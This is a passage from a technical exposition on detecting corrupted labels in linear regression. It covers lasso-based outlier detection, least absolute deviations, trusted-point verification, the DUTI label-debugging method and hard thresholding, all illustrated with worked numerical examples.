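Other methods benefit from the same assumption. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) presents a method that removes suspected outliers in rounds and estimates β consistently even as the corrupted share tends to one. The bound of d'Orsi and colleagues for Huber's method has the same factor, 1/(1 − η)², as the estimate for the lasso, where 1 − η is the clean share. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*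 gives evidence that a broad class of efficient algorithms can't avoid this quadratic dependence, even if the clean labels contain no noise. All these results are about estimating β, not identifying the corrupted points.

Even when the errors are independent, recovery can fail if the inputs are too uneven. Outside the Gaussian case, d'Orsi and colleagues require that no combination of features be concentrated on a few observations, and they show that some such condition is necessary. If a feature is non-zero for only three films and two of those films have wrong ratings, its true coefficient can't be recovered, however many other films are rated.

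Accidents can also depend on the inputs. Suppose a faulty form records the ratings of long films on the wrong scale. Nobody intended any harm, but the errors now follow a feature, and their pulls no longer cancel. The same is true of Company A's hired users if they choose which films to promote by looking at what the films are like. For them, the limits that allow any signs are the safe ones to use. (They apply when the clean labels are noisy, and the noise-free case is different.)

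Those limits can be too pessimistic for a real attack. Suppose the hired users raise the ratings of films that score high on some fixed combination of features and lower the ratings of those that score low, without aiming at any particular genuine customer. With 1,500 ratings and randomly placed errors, the signed sums then stay below 1 until about 27% of the ratings are corrupted, regardless of the number of features. Aiming the same attack at the longest clean point lowers the limit to 17% with 15 features, and lowers it further with more features. An adversary who can't see the inputs is no more dangerous than chance, unless the model has an intercept and all the errors have the same sign.

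## What changes when the clean labels contain no noise?

Some labels follow exactly from the inputs. For example, an invoice total is a sum of quantities times prices, so a total that is off by a cent is wrong. The model for such data is y = Xβ + γ, with no noise term, so every clean point lies exactly on the true line.

With noise, the flagging threshold k had to be at least 2e_max/(1 − α), where e_max is the largest residual in a fit to the clean points alone and α is the incoherence number. Without noise, e_max is zero, so any positive threshold avoids flagging clean points if α is below 1. The smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to k, so a low enough threshold can detect errors of any size.

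As k goes to zero, the squared-error term outweighs the penalty more and more, and in the limit the line and the error terms must together fit every label exactly. We then minimise the sum of the |γ_i| subject to y = Xβ + γ. Since γ_i has to equal y_i − x_i'β, the problem is to minimise

Σ |y_i − x_i'β|

over β. This method is called least absolute deviations, and we flag every point that isn't exactly on the fitted line. If β is exactly right, the non-zero residuals are the errors themselves. Estimating β exactly therefore also identifies T, which is far from true with noisy labels.

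Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, studied the method as a way to correct transmission errors. A sender encodes p numbers β as n numbers Xβ, with n larger than p, and the channel changes some of the n numbers arbitrarily. The receiver knows X and wants to recover β. To remove the absolute values, we give each observation a bound u_i and minimise the sum of the u_i subject to −u_i ≤ y_i − x_i'β ≤ u_i. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

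### The exact condition

Least absolute deviations recovers β for every possible set of errors on at most t points if and only if the inputs satisfy this condition: for every direction v other than 0 and every set K of t points,

Σ_K |x_i'v| < Σ_rest |x_i'v|.

The left side measures how far the line moves at the points in K when β changes by v, and the right side measures how far it moves at all the other points.

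To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose it holds and compare the true β with any other candidate β + v. Let K contain all the corrupted points. At the true β, the absolute residuals add up to Σ_K |γ_i|. At β + v, the points outside K have residuals of size |x_i'v|. Those in K have residuals γ_i − x_i'v, whose size is at least |γ_i| − |x_i'v| by the triangle inequality. The total at β + v is therefore at least

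Σ_K |γ_i| + Σ_rest |x_i'v| − Σ_K |x_i'v|,

which is larger than the total at the true β. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, use the same argument.

If the condition fails for some v and K, an adversary can add x_i'v to the label of every point in K. These labels then lie exactly on the line for β + v, while the rest still lie on the true line. The absolute residuals add up to Σ_K |x_i'v| for the true line and Σ_rest |x_i'v| for the line for β + v. The second sum is no larger, so the method may not choose the true line.

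With a single feature, the condition is easy to check: the t largest inputs, in absolute value, must add up to less than all the others. In the ten-point example this means that a must be below 10, the same limit as for sparse outlier regression. With several features, we have to search over directions as well. A designer of codes can avoid the search by drawing X at random, but in ordinary regression the training data fix X. Mitra, Veeraraghavan and Chellappa derive conditions for that case. (Zhang and colleagues also work without noise when they choose which labels to verify.)

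### An example where only the lasso fails

The two limits are equal in the ten-point example because all the clean inputs have the same size. A different example has nine clean points at x = 1, one clean point at x = 3 and one corrupted point at x = 8. The true slope is 0 and the error is 24.

The squared clean inputs add up to 18, so α is 8 × 3/18 = 1.33, and the incoherence condition fails at the clean point at x = 3. But 8 is less than 9 + 3 = 12, so the exact condition holds. The flagged sets are:

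| Threshold k | Flagged |
|---|---|
| above 7.02 | none |
| between 4.41 and 7.02 | the clean point at 3 |
| between 0 and 4.41 | the corrupted point and the clean point at 3 |
| least absolute deviations | the corrupted point |

For every positive threshold k below 4.41, the fitted slope is 5k/9. The clean point at 3 then has a residual of size 1.67k and an estimated error of size 0.67k. The point is still falsely flagged however small k is, but its estimated error shrinks to zero with k. At k = 0.01, the estimated errors are about 0.007 in size for the clean point and 23.95 for the corrupted one. Without noise, an analyst could therefore use the lasso to identify the corrupted point by ignoring tiny estimated errors.

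The difference comes from how hard each point pulls on the line. In units of k, the corrupted point pulls with force 1 at distance 8. Under sparse outlier regression, an unflagged clean point pulls back with a force equal to its residual, so the clean points offer no resistance until the line tilts. When the point at 3 reaches its full force of 1, the nine points at 1 have reached only a third of theirs. Multiplied by distance, the clean points' pulls total 3 + 9/3 = 6, which is less than the corrupted point's 8, so the line tilts further and the point at 3 crosses the threshold.

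Under least absolute deviations, a point exactly on the line can resist with any force up to 1. Together, the clean points can then resist with up to 12 without the line moving. A force of 2/3 at each is enough to balance the corrupted point.

The incoherence condition is never the weaker of the two. Write S for X_C'X_C. For any corrupted point i and direction v,

x_i'v = Σ (x_i'S^(-1)x_j)(x_j'v),

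where the sum runs over the clean points j. Taking absolute values and adding up over the corrupted points gives each clean |x_j'v| a weight of at most α, so

Σ_T |x_i'v| ≤ α Σ_C |x_j'v|.

If α is below 1, the exact condition therefore holds for the corrupted set T.

In *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization*, Wright and Ma (2008) found the same gap in a related problem that also penalises β. Their proof needs a list of balancing forces that are all below 1. The natural candidate is the least squares solution, which in our problem gives the signed sums from the section on false flags. They report that this candidate usually exceeds the limit, but only in a few entries. In a simulation with 3,000 observations, 65% of them corrupted, 39 of its 2,240 entries were too large. Reducing these and spreading the excess over the other entries gave a valid list after five rounds.

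### How many errors can it correct?

As before, no method can guarantee recovery once half the labels may be wrong. Candes and Tao prove a guarantee for a much smaller fraction of errors. For Gaussian inputs, it covers every choice of error positions, signs and sizes, but only up to 2.3 errors per 10,000 labels with two observations per feature, and 3.6 with four. They call these numbers overly pessimistic. In their simulations, with errors at random positions and Gaussian sizes, the method always recovered β up to about 17% corruption with two observations per feature and 34% with four.

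Dwork and colleagues found the exact limit on the fraction of points that can be corrupted by an adversary who sees the inputs and chooses everything about the errors. With Gaussian inputs and many more observations than features, the limit is 23.9%. For any one direction v, the numbers x_i'v are independent Gaussians, and the adversary does the most damage by corrupting the points where |x_i'v| is largest. The exact condition fails once those points account for half the sum of all the |x_i'v|. For a standard Gaussian, the values with absolute value above √(2 log 2) = 1.18 account for half the sum, and they make up 23.9% of all values.

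The result needs so many observations because the condition has to hold in every direction at once. In the proof, the number of observations needed per feature grows roughly like 2π/(0.239 − η)³, where η is the corrupted share. Taken literally, this formula requires about 100,000 observations per feature when 20% are corrupted.

If the adversary can corrupt more than 23.9% of the labels, they can choose any false β' and make the method return it exactly. They do this by changing the labels where the lines for β' and the true β differ most.

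The limit rises if the positions of the errors don't depend on the inputs, even if the errors' sizes and signs do. The corrupted points then account for about a share η of the total in every direction, so the exact condition holds when η is below one half. If the errors are also random and equally likely to be positive or negative, Dwork and colleagues prove recovery for any share below 100%, given enough data.

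These cases match the ones in the last section. The incoherence figures here are the estimates for 1,500 Gaussian points with 15 features, and the others are limits for many observations per feature:

| Positions of the errors | Signs | Limit from incoherence | Least absolute deviations, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen after seeing the inputs | any | about 5% | 23.9% |
| fixed in advance | any | about 17% | 50% |
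| fixed in advance | random | any share below 100% | any share below 100% |

As the number of features grows, the incoherence limits fall, but the limits for least absolute deviations don't, provided the number of observations grows in proportion.

Candes and Tao could reach 34% in simulations, although the worst-case limit is at most 23.9%, because their errors had random positions and signs (see the table). Dwork and colleagues give the same explanation for similar experiments, in which the errors did not depend on the inputs.

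Gaussian inputs are a favourable case. Dwork and colleagues also study inputs where two thirds of the values are zero and the rest have the same magnitude and are equally likely to be positive or negative. The worst-case limit for these inputs can't exceed one sixth, because any one feature is non-zero for a third of the points, and corrupting half of those makes the two sides of the exact condition equal.

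### Nearly all the pixels wrong

Wright and Ma prove recovery for any corrupted share below 100%, even when there are more features than observations. In their face-recognition problem, the observations are the pixels of a new photograph, the features are stored photographs of many people, and β should be non-zero only for photographs of the right person. They minimise Σ|β_j| + Σ|γ_i| subject to y = Xβ + γ, whereas plain least absolute deviations minimises only Σ|γ_i|.

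The positions and signs of the errors must be random, but their sizes can be anything. The true β must have no negative entries, and the ratio of its non-zero entries to pixels must tend to zero. Unusually, all the columns of X are small random deviations from one common vector, because photographs of faces look much alike to a computer. In a database of 38 people, recognition was almost perfect until about 60% of the pixels were randomly corrupted. The theorem assumes that the corrupted pixels are scattered, so it does not apply to a scarf, which covers a block of neighbouring pixels.

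Nguyen and Tran call these conditions stringent, and later work relaxed some of them. *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization* (2011) replaces the special design with columns from an orthogonal matrix and still allows close to 100% of the labels to be corrupted. It also covers the case where all the labels contain small noise, but recovery is then approximate.

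### A pursuit method for sparse coefficients

Xu, Li and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Sparse Signal Recovery with Outliers*, also treat problems with more features than observations, but they limit the number of non-zero coefficients directly instead of penalising them. They minimise the sum of absolute residuals over all β with at most s non-zero entries. This problem isn't convex, so they use a search that adds features gradually:

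1. Start with β = 0.
2. In round r, move β in a direction that reduces the sum of absolute residuals, and keep only the r largest coefficients.
3. Improve those r coefficients with several more steps of the same kind, leaving the others at zero.
4. Stop when the smaller half of the residuals is almost zero. Otherwise go on to round r + 1.

The step length depends only on the smaller residuals (in the experiments, those up to the median), so huge errors don't affect it. The analyst doesn't need to know s.

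For Gaussian inputs, the search provably finds the right features and the exact coefficients after s rounds, with high probability, if four conditions hold. The non-zero coefficients must not differ too much in size, the number of observations must be of order s times the logarithm of the number of features, the step length must lie in a certain range, and the corrupted share must be below one half minus a term that depends on the design.

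The theorem is stated without an assumption about who chooses the positions of the errors, but its proof treats a subset of the observations as an ordinary Gaussian sample. This is justified only if nobody used the inputs to choose that subset. An adversary who does use them can make a false β fit better than the true one whenever the share of errors exceeds 23.9%, so the 50% limit is best read as a result for error positions fixed in advance.

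In the main tests, Xu and colleagues used 1,000 observations and 5,000 features, of which 5 or 10 were active, and put errors at random positions. With Gaussian coefficients, the method recovered β in at least 99 of 100 trials at every corruption rate from 5% to 50%. With half the labels corrupted, an earlier method that requires s as an input succeeded in 71 trials when 5 features were active and in only 5 trials when 10 were active. The earlier method took about 10 seconds per trial, compared with 2 to 4.5 seconds for the newer one.

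These errors were very easy to see. The inputs had a standard deviation of 1/1,000, so with 5 active features a typical clean label was about 0.002 in size. The errors had a standard deviation of 10. An analyst could have flagged every label larger than 0.01 in size, without fitting any model, and missed fewer than one error in 500 on average. The tests show that the search works when errors are huge, but they provide little evidence about errors that resemble clean labels, which least absolute deviations should in principle also find. The experiments also used a step length well outside the range that the paper calculates from its theory for a typical case.

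Xu and colleagues also reconstructed images of handwritten digits from 700 measurements, a tenth of them corrupted. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 84 and 110, compared with 3 to 9 for the earlier method. Only a variant that is given s was faster than the earlier method in the paper's timings, although the paper reports an advantage in speed. The version that isn't given s took 7 to 11 seconds per image, compared with less than 1.5 for the earlier method.

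### When small errors return

With any noise in the clean labels, flagging every non-zero residual would again flag nearly all the points. The estimate of β is much less sensitive to this noise. Dwork and colleagues prove that if every clean label is off by at most δ, the error in β is at most cδ, where the constant c depends on the share of corrupted labels but not on the size of the gross errors. This holds for any gross errors in up to the same 23.9% of labels. *Highly robust error correction by convex programming* obtains a similar kind of result by allowing for a small amount of noise in each label inside the linear program, and recovery is again exact when the noise is zero.

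Such a bound makes it possible to identify T with a cutoff on the residuals. The residual of a clean point i is at most δ(1 + c|x_i|). If every gross error is more than twice the largest of these limits, a cutoff at the largest limit separates the corrupted points from the clean ones, even when α is above 1. Setting the cutoff requires knowing δ and c, and the proof doesn't give a usable value for c.

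## How much do verified points help, and which should be verified?

If Company A pays an expert to rate some films, it gets a trusted pool: m observations with inputs X̃ and labels ỹ that contain ordinary noise but no gross errors. Zhang and colleagues add these observations to the objective:

(1/2n)‖y − Xβ − γ‖² + (η/2m)‖ỹ − X̃β‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

The trusted points have no error terms, so the method cannot flag them. The weight η sets how much they count. If we multiply the objective by n, each trusted point has weight w = ηn/m, compared with 1 for an ordinary point.

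A trusted point pulls the line towards its label with a force of w times its residual, and this force has no cap. The conditions for recovery keep their form. In the incoherence number, the trusted inputs join the clean ones inside the inverse:

α = the largest, over the clean points j among the original ratings, of Σ |x_j'(X_C'X_C + wX̃'X̃)^(-1)x_i|.

In the ten-point example with a = 12 and an error of 24, α is 1.2 and the method flags the ten clean labels. Adding one trusted point at x = 2 with label 0 and weight 1 raises the term being inverted to 10 + 4 = 14, so α falls to 12/14 = 0.86. The fitted slope is also 0.86, so the clean residuals stay below the threshold and the method flags only the corrupted point.

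Without the trusted point, the wrong explanation, a line with slope 2 and ten errors of size 2, has an objective value of 20, lower than the 24 for the true explanation. That line misses the trusted label by 4, so including the trusted point raises its objective value by ½ × 4² = 8, to 28.

Trusted data can help the method identify false labels even when they outnumber the clean ones. In the intercept model with ten clean labels at 0 and twelve false ones at 100, the method flagged the clean labels. Adding three trusted labels at 0 with weight 1 reduces α from 12/10 to 12/13, and the method then flags exactly the twelve false labels.

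Research on learning from partly verified data has found the same benefit for estimation. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) introduced the "semi-verified" model to study how much a few verified points help in extracting information from a large untrusted data set. According to *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025), robust estimation is in general impossible if every point has at least a 50% chance of being corrupted, but a small amount of trusted data can make consistent estimation possible. In the experiments of *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), a relatively small clean data set was enough to protect the learner, though the paper does not determine how the benefit depends on the size of that set.

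Verified labels can also reveal errors that no method could otherwise detect. In the earlier example, where only the hired users had rated documentaries, a single verified documentary rating would show that they had inflated the scores. In the theory, adding this rating makes the matrix to be inverted nonsingular, so the eigenvalue condition holds. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding trusted data never makes this condition harder to satisfy.

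### Where a verified point has an effect

Write S for X_C'X_C. Without trusted data, a unit pull at corrupted point i shifts the line at clean point j by x_j'S^(-1)x_i. One trusted point x̃ with weight w changes this shift to

x_j'S^(-1)x_i − w(x_j'S^(-1)x̃)(x̃'S^(-1)x_i) / (1 + w x̃'S^(-1)x̃).

The factor x̃'S^(-1)x_i is how far corrupted point i would move the line at x̃. If it is zero, verifying x̃ does not counter that point, whatever the weight.

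The orthogonal design, with clean points at distances |f_i| and corrupted points at distances |r_i|, shows this most clearly. With a trusted point at distance |g_i| in each direction, the incoherence number becomes

α = the largest |r_i f_i| / (f_i² + w g_i²).

Suppose the corrupted point in one direction is at distance 2 and the clean one is at distance 1, so α is 2. A trusted point at distance 1.5 in the same direction, with weight 1, reduces α to 2/3.25 ≈ 0.62. A hundred trusted points in other directions would leave α at 2.

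A trusted point's effect grows with the square of its distance, so one point at distance 3 helps as much as nine at distance 1 when all have the same weight. Zhang and colleagues prove this equivalence because A may have no film that extreme and need to verify several milder ones instead.

### A verified point can make recovery fail

The correction in the formula above can have either sign, so a trusted point can also increase the shift at some clean points. Suppose we fit a line with an intercept and a slope. Four clean points are at x = 1, four at x = −1, one at x = 4 and one at x = −4. Nine corrupted points are at x = 0, all with large positive errors, and the threshold is 1. The corrupted points raise the whole line by 0.9, so α is 0.9 and the method flags no clean labels.

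Suppose we now verify the label at x = 4, which is correct, with weight 1. This lowers the line there from 0.9 to 0.6 but also tilts it, raising it to 1.08 at x = −4. That is above the threshold, so the method wrongly flags the clean point at x = −4.

More weight on the trusted pool does not always relax the incoherence condition, although Zhang and colleagues say in their main text that it does. In their own numerical example, with three features, six clean points and two corrupted ones, adding two trusted points raises α from 0.96 to 1.28. (They don't state the weight. A weight of 3 reproduces their figure, and a weight of 1 gives 1.21.) At the clean point where the condition fails, the shift from one corrupted point nearly doubles, from 0.43 to 0.81, while the shift from the other hardly changes.

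The problem disappears when the trusted pool is large compared with the number of features and comes from the same distribution as the other inputs. The trusted points then hold the line down in every direction about equally, and α shrinks by the factor

(n − t)/(n − t + ηn).

At weight 1, ηn equals m, so m verified ratings reduce α by as much as m additional clean ratings would. A larger weight increases the effect of each verified rating. For random inputs, the tolerable share of corrupted points is multiplied by 1 + η. With 1,500 ratings and 15 features, η = 1 would raise the earlier estimate from 17% to about 34%.

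### How much weight?

The gain for random inputs depends on η and not directly on m. However, trusted labels contain noise too, so if A verifies only a few films and gives them a heavy weight, the fit will depend on the noise in those few labels.

The ten-point example with a = 12 and a trusted point at x = 2 shows the trade-off. The third column assumes no noise and k = 1. The last column gives the standard deviation, at x = 12, of the line fitted to only the clean and trusted points when every label has noise of standard deviation σ.

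| Weight w | α | Smallest detectable error | Uncertainty of the line at x = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | no error is detectable | 3.8σ |
| 1 | 0.86 | 11.3 | 3.2σ |
| 10 | 0.24 | 3.9 | 4.9σ |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 5.9σ |

More weight reduces the bias that hides small errors, but beyond a weight of 1 it makes the line less certain. The heavy weight helps overall here because the bias falls by much more than the uncertainty rises.

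Relying heavily on verified ratings can make detection worse when few ratings are corrupted. Suppose A has 1,500 ratings, only a few of them corrupted, with 15 features each, and 20 verified ratings with the usual noise. α is already low, so there is little bias to remove. If A relied almost entirely on the verified ratings, the typical residual of a clean point would rise from about σ to 2.2σ, because 20 ratings determine 15 coefficients poorly. The flagging threshold would also have to rise, so smaller errors would go undetected.

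Zhang and colleagues' bound on the threshold contains the factor

max{1, √(w/L)} / (1 − α),

where the noise in the trusted labels has variance σ²/L, with L at least 1. Raising w up to L therefore has no cost in the bound, and L is also the weight that ordinary weighted least squares would give these labels. Above L, the bound grows like √w without limit. This exaggerates the cost, since the fit approaches the one that gives the trusted labels absolute priority, and the clean residuals from that fit are finite. The best choice of η is still an open question, according to the paper.

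### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues measured how the smallest detectable error changes with the size of the trusted pool. They simulated 500 observations with 90 Gaussian features and 50 corrupted labels. The noise had standard deviation 0.1, and its variance was ten times smaller in the trusted labels. Without trusted data, exact recovery succeeded in all 50 trials once the smallest error exceeded 2.9. With 100 trusted points, 2.4 was enough. (The printed penalty again seems to lack the factor σ. Taken literally, it gives a threshold of 6.2, too high to find errors of that size.)

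A hundred carefully labelled points lowered the floor by about a sixth, from 29σ to 24σ, which is a modest gain if each label requires an expert. The experiment also doesn't show how much of that gain came from verification, since a hundred more ordinary observations would have helped too.

Audio data for 500 songs gave similar results, with up to 160 trusted points. In this experiment, the researchers verified songs already in the data set, which also lets an analyst compare the old and new labels directly. Verifying 160 of the 500 songs at random would expose 16 of the 50 wrong labels on average, before any regression.

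The algorithm that chooses the penalty by repeated halving recovered the exact set of corrupted points about as often with 100 trusted points as with none, which Zhang and colleagues list as a drawback. A likely reason is that the algorithm uses only the original data to estimate the noise and determine when to stop.

They also compared this algorithm with three other ways of using trusted labels, on data with 15 features and 10% of the labels corrupted. One was least squares on both pools together. The other two were linear versions of image-classification methods, one that learns to correct noisy labels and one that encourages similar inputs to have similar labels. Only sparse outlier regression effectively identified the corrupted set. The label-correcting method estimated β best, especially with many trusted points.

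### Choosing labels to verify against an adversary

An expert can rate only films that exist, so a designer can't place trusted inputs wherever they would be most useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore set up a game in which A chooses a set D of m existing observations to verify, an adversary who knows D corrupts up to t labels, and A tries to identify the corrupted ones. Correct labels contain no noise in this setting, so A minimises the sum of the |γ_i| while fitting the verified labels exactly.

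Theorem 9 in the preprint (Theorem 4 in the journal version) guarantees success under the exact condition from the last section, but needs it only for directions v that leave the line unchanged at every verified point:

Σ_K |x_i'v| < Σ_rest |x_i'v| for every set K of t points and every v ≠ 0 with x_i'v = 0 on D.

A verified label rules out any false line that misses it, so the adversary needs one that agrees with the true line at every point in D and still passes through enough of the other labels. If the condition fails, there are errors for which A is not guaranteed to recover the signed set correctly.

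Suppose a dataset has two features and up to three corrupted labels. Five films have inputs (1, 0), eleven have (0, 1), and one has (0, 3). The adversary can corrupt three of the first five labels and make a false coefficient for the first feature look right, since only two correct labels contradict it. The second feature is safe because its three largest inputs add up to 5, less than the total of 9 for the others.

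If A verifies any of the first five films, it fixes the first coefficient, and the adversary can't win. But the film with the highest leverage is the one at (0, 3), and verifying that one leaves the first feature unprotected. So leverage is not a reliable way to choose which labels to check.

To choose D in general, we first find the adversary's best attack for a given D. The adversary looks for the direction v and the set K that maximise

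Σ_K |x_i'v| − Σ_rest |x_i'v|,

subject to x_i'v = 0 at the verified points and |x_i'v| ≤ 1 everywhere. The second constraint only prevents the numbers from growing without limit. In the film example, the maximum is 1 with no verification or with the high-leverage choice, and 0 if A verifies one of the first five films.

A then picks the D that minimizes this maximum. Zhang and colleagues write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which combines continuous variables with yes-or-no ones. Each observation has three yes-or-no variables, indicating whether it is in D, whether it is in K, and the sign of x_i'v. If the adversary's only solution is to leave the line unchanged, verifying D guarantees recovery (Theorem 13, or Theorem 5 in the journal version).

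They tested the program on samples from Concrete Slump, a small data set with seven features, against two simpler rules, verifying the points with the highest leverage and verifying random points. The simulated adversary chose its errors by solving the maximisation above. The program's choices led to exact recovery clearly more often than the high-leverage rule or no verification. Random choices sometimes worked in small samples but did worse overall, even though they faced a weaker adversary that didn't know which points A would verify. The results were similar when they added a little noise to the labels, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

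The amount of computation seriously limits this approach. The researchers tried every possible D and solved the adversary's problem for each. Choosing 5 of 30 points this way requires solving 142,506 problems, and choosing 5 of 1,500 requires solving over 60 trillion. The researchers mention faster algorithms for such two-level programs but didn't test them on this problem.

The theory also covers only a narrow range of budgets. Without noise, p verified points with linearly independent inputs determine β exactly, and any error in the other points then appears as a residual. The choice of D therefore matters only when A's budget is fewer than p labels, which means at most six for the concrete data.

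Even in that range, choosing carefully which points to verify may help little. With Gaussian inputs and many observations per feature, the 23.9% limit from the last section applies in every direction. Verifying fewer than p points leaves some direction unconstrained, so the limit doesn't rise until A determines every coefficient. The program is most useful when a few observations contain most of the information about some feature, as in the film example.

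With noisy labels, p verified points give only a rough estimate of β, and there is no theorem on which points to choose. Zhang and colleagues also require A to choose all of D at once. An expert might do better by verifying a few labels, looking at what the method flags and then choosing the next ones to verify, but Zhang and colleagues leave such adaptive methods to future work.

### Changing labels until the model agrees

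DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), the earlier method of Zhang, Zhu and Wright, is not limited to linear models. It changes as few labels as possible so that the retrained model fits both the trusted labels and the changed ones. It then flags the observations whose labels it changed and suggests the new labels as corrections.

For regression, write δ_i for the change to label i and ℓ for the model's loss. DUTI minimises

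(1/m) Σ c_i ℓ(trusted point i) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(training point i with label y_i + δ_i) + (μ/n) Σ |δ_i|,

where c_i is the expert's confidence in trusted label i and μ sets the price of a change. Both losses use the model trained on the changed labels, so each new δ requires retraining. The algorithm starts with μ just high enough to prevent any change, then halves it until the number of flagged points exceeds what the expert is willing to check.

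If the model is ordinary least squares, δ is −γ, and the second term is ‖(I − H)(y − γ)‖²/n. Apart from a constant factor, this is the squared error in the lasso for γ alone. But sparse outlier regression fits the line directly to the trusted labels, while DUTI fits it only to the training labels, after changing them, and uses the trusted labels to check the result.

DUTI can find systematic errors that look self-consistent. In one test, Zhang, Zhu and Wright drew 100 points from a noisy sine curve and flipped its second peak, which made 24 labels wrong. They then verified three new points near one side of that peak. The top 25 points DUTI flagged covered the whole flipped peak, while two simpler methods flagged only points near the verified ones and missed half the errors.

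They also tested DUTI on classification tasks:

| Data | Training points | Wrong labels | Trusted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applications | 340 | 96 | 40 |
| Adult income | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |

On the loan and income data, DUTI found more of the wrong labels at a given precision than the three comparison methods. On the digit data, it found errors slightly better than the best of those methods, and it suggested the right digit for more than half of the wrong labels within its first 200 flags.

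The errors in all these tests were simulated. For the loan data, the researchers trained a classifier on older applicants and counted any label that disagreed with it as wrong. Some of those labels may record reasonable decisions, so the test measures agreement with the classifier as much as detection of real mistakes.

One of the competing methods used influence functions, which estimate how a small change in each training label would affect the predictions for the trusted points. Zhang, Zhu and Wright show that this method is a first-order approximation to a simplified DUTI. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) still uses the approach, and found over 90% of the mislabelled images in a set of handwritten digits while flagging fewer than 1% of the correctly labelled ones. On chest X-rays, the mislabelled images had higher influence scores on average but were harder to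 separate from the correctly labelled ones.

DUTI retrains the model repeatedly, which limited it to a few thousand training points. *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* adapts the algorithm to larger data sets and lets users build up the trusted set as they inspect and correct labels on screen.

Unlike sparse outlier regression, DUTI has no theorem giving conditions under which the flagged set is correct. Zhang, Zhu and Wright stress that the trusted items must be informative. In their toy example, a ministry hires wizards by ancestry as well as education, although only education should count. Verifying that it should hire a well-educated applicant from an old wizarding family and reject an uneducated one reveals nothing, because the biased labels already match those decisions. As in the orthogonal design, verified points help only where the errors have changed the model's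 predictions.

A model can also disagree with a trusted label when every training label is correct. The model may be too simple for the true relation or may have overfitted the noise, or the trusted points may lie far from the training data. In each case, DUTI changes correct labels to make the model agree with the trusted ones. If the expert finds that the flagged labels are all correct, the researchers advise checking the model or the coverage of the data for the fault.

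## What can be identified where the lasso fails?

If the incoherence number is above 1 and nobody can verify any labels, the remaining option is to replace the lasso. The standard demonstration uses 75 artificial cases that Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published in 1984, on which She and Owen found no l1 penalty that worked. Cases 1–10 are corrupted, with labels about 10 too high, and cases 11–14 are clean but have high leverage. At a threshold based on a robust noise estimate, the l1 method gave cases 11–14 estimated errors between −7.6 and −9.7 and flagged none of the corrupted cases.

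She and Owen then replaced soft-thresholding with hard thresholding, which sets γ_i to r_i if |r_i| > k and to 0 otherwise. With this rule, the algorithm flagged only cases 1–10 and estimated their errors to be between 9.7 and 10.8.

### Why the thresholding rule matters

The 75-point example is a one-feature imitation of these data. It has 61 clean points at x = ±1 and four clean points at x = 12, all with label 0, and ten corrupted points at x = 10 with label 10. The true slope is 0, and there is no noise or intercept.

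Least squares gives a slope of 0.61. The ten corrupted points pull the line so close that their residuals are only 3.9, while the four distant clean points have residuals of 7.3 in size. The two rules, both starting from this fit, end up flagging these points:

| Threshold k | Soft thresholding (l1) | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| above 7.33 | none | none |
| 3.89 to 7.33 | the four distant clean points | the four distant clean points |
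| 1.05 to 3.89 | the four distant clean points | the ten corrupted points |
| 0.61 to 1.05 | the four and the ten | the ten corrupted points |
| below 0.61 | the four and the ten | all 75 points |

The l1 method fails here because α is 1.88. The squared clean inputs sum to 61 + 4 × 144 = 637, so one corrupted point can shift the line at x = 12 by 10 × 12/637 = 0.19 thresholds, and ten can shift it by 1.88. No point has a leverage above 0.09, so checking each point's leverage separately would not reveal the problem. She and Owen describe the general problem in terms of the matrix I − H. When outliers have high leverage, their columns can be strongly correlated with those of clean points, which makes the outliers hard to distinguish from clean points with the lasso.

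Under soft thresholding, a flagged point still pulls on the line with force k. Under hard thresholding, its error term absorbs the whole residual, so the point no longer pulls on the line. At k = 2, the first fit flags all fourteen distant points. Only the 61 near points then pull the line towards their own labels, and the slope falls by about 4% per pass. After 35 passes, the residuals of the four clean distant points drop below the threshold, and the algorithm stops flagging them. The residuals of the corrupted points meanwhile grow towards 10.

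The starting point matters, because the hard-thresholding objective isn't convex. Take the ten-point example with a = 12 and an error of 24. The least squares residuals are 1.87 in size for the clean points and 1.56 for the corrupted one. From that start, hard thresholding fails at every k:

- above 1.87 it flags nothing;
- between 1.56 and 1.87 it flags the ten clean points;
- below 1.56 it flags everything and never moves.

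If we instead start from the median of the ratios y_i/x_i, which is 0, it flags only the corrupted point for any threshold below 24.

She and Owen therefore recommend starting from a robust fit, although starting with all error terms at zero happened to work on the 1984 data. They also warn that the computation needed for the most robust starting fits grows exponentially with the number of features, so 15 features is already a lot. If the starting fit is bad, hard thresholding may not repair it.

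They write that the l1 penalty "fails to deliver a robust estimator". Its breakdown point, the share of arbitrarily bad observations an estimate can withstand, is zero, because one corrupted point with an extreme enough input can ruin the fit. In their simulation with 200 outliers at one distant location, hard thresholding missed fewer than one outlier on average, while even the MM-estimator, a popular robust regression method, missed 96% of them.

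For their algorithm, She and Owen prove only that the objective never increases and that any limit is a stationary point. They give no conditions under which the flagged set equals T. Loh and Wainwright's theorem on nonconvex penalties does address the set itself, but it requires sufficiently large errors.

### When is there only one explanation?

In the 75-point example, a line with slope 1 fits all 10 corrupted labels but requires errors on the 65 clean ones. Those errors add up to 61 + 4 × 12 = 109, compared with 100 for the true explanation, so the true explanation is only slightly better by total error size. The gap is much larger by number of errors, since the true explanation requires 10 and the slope-1 line requires 65.

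How many errors could a method handle if it could find the explanation with the fewest? Without noise, the answer is simple. Suppose that every set of n − 2t rows of X has full column rank, which means that those observations alone would determine β. Then at most one explanation of the labels involves t or fewer errors. The proof takes three lines:

1. Let y = Xβ + γ = Xβ' + γ', where γ and γ' each have at most t non-zero entries.
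2. Then X(β − β') = γ' − γ, which is zero in at least n − 2t rows.
3. Those rows have full column rank, so β = β', and therefore γ = γ'.

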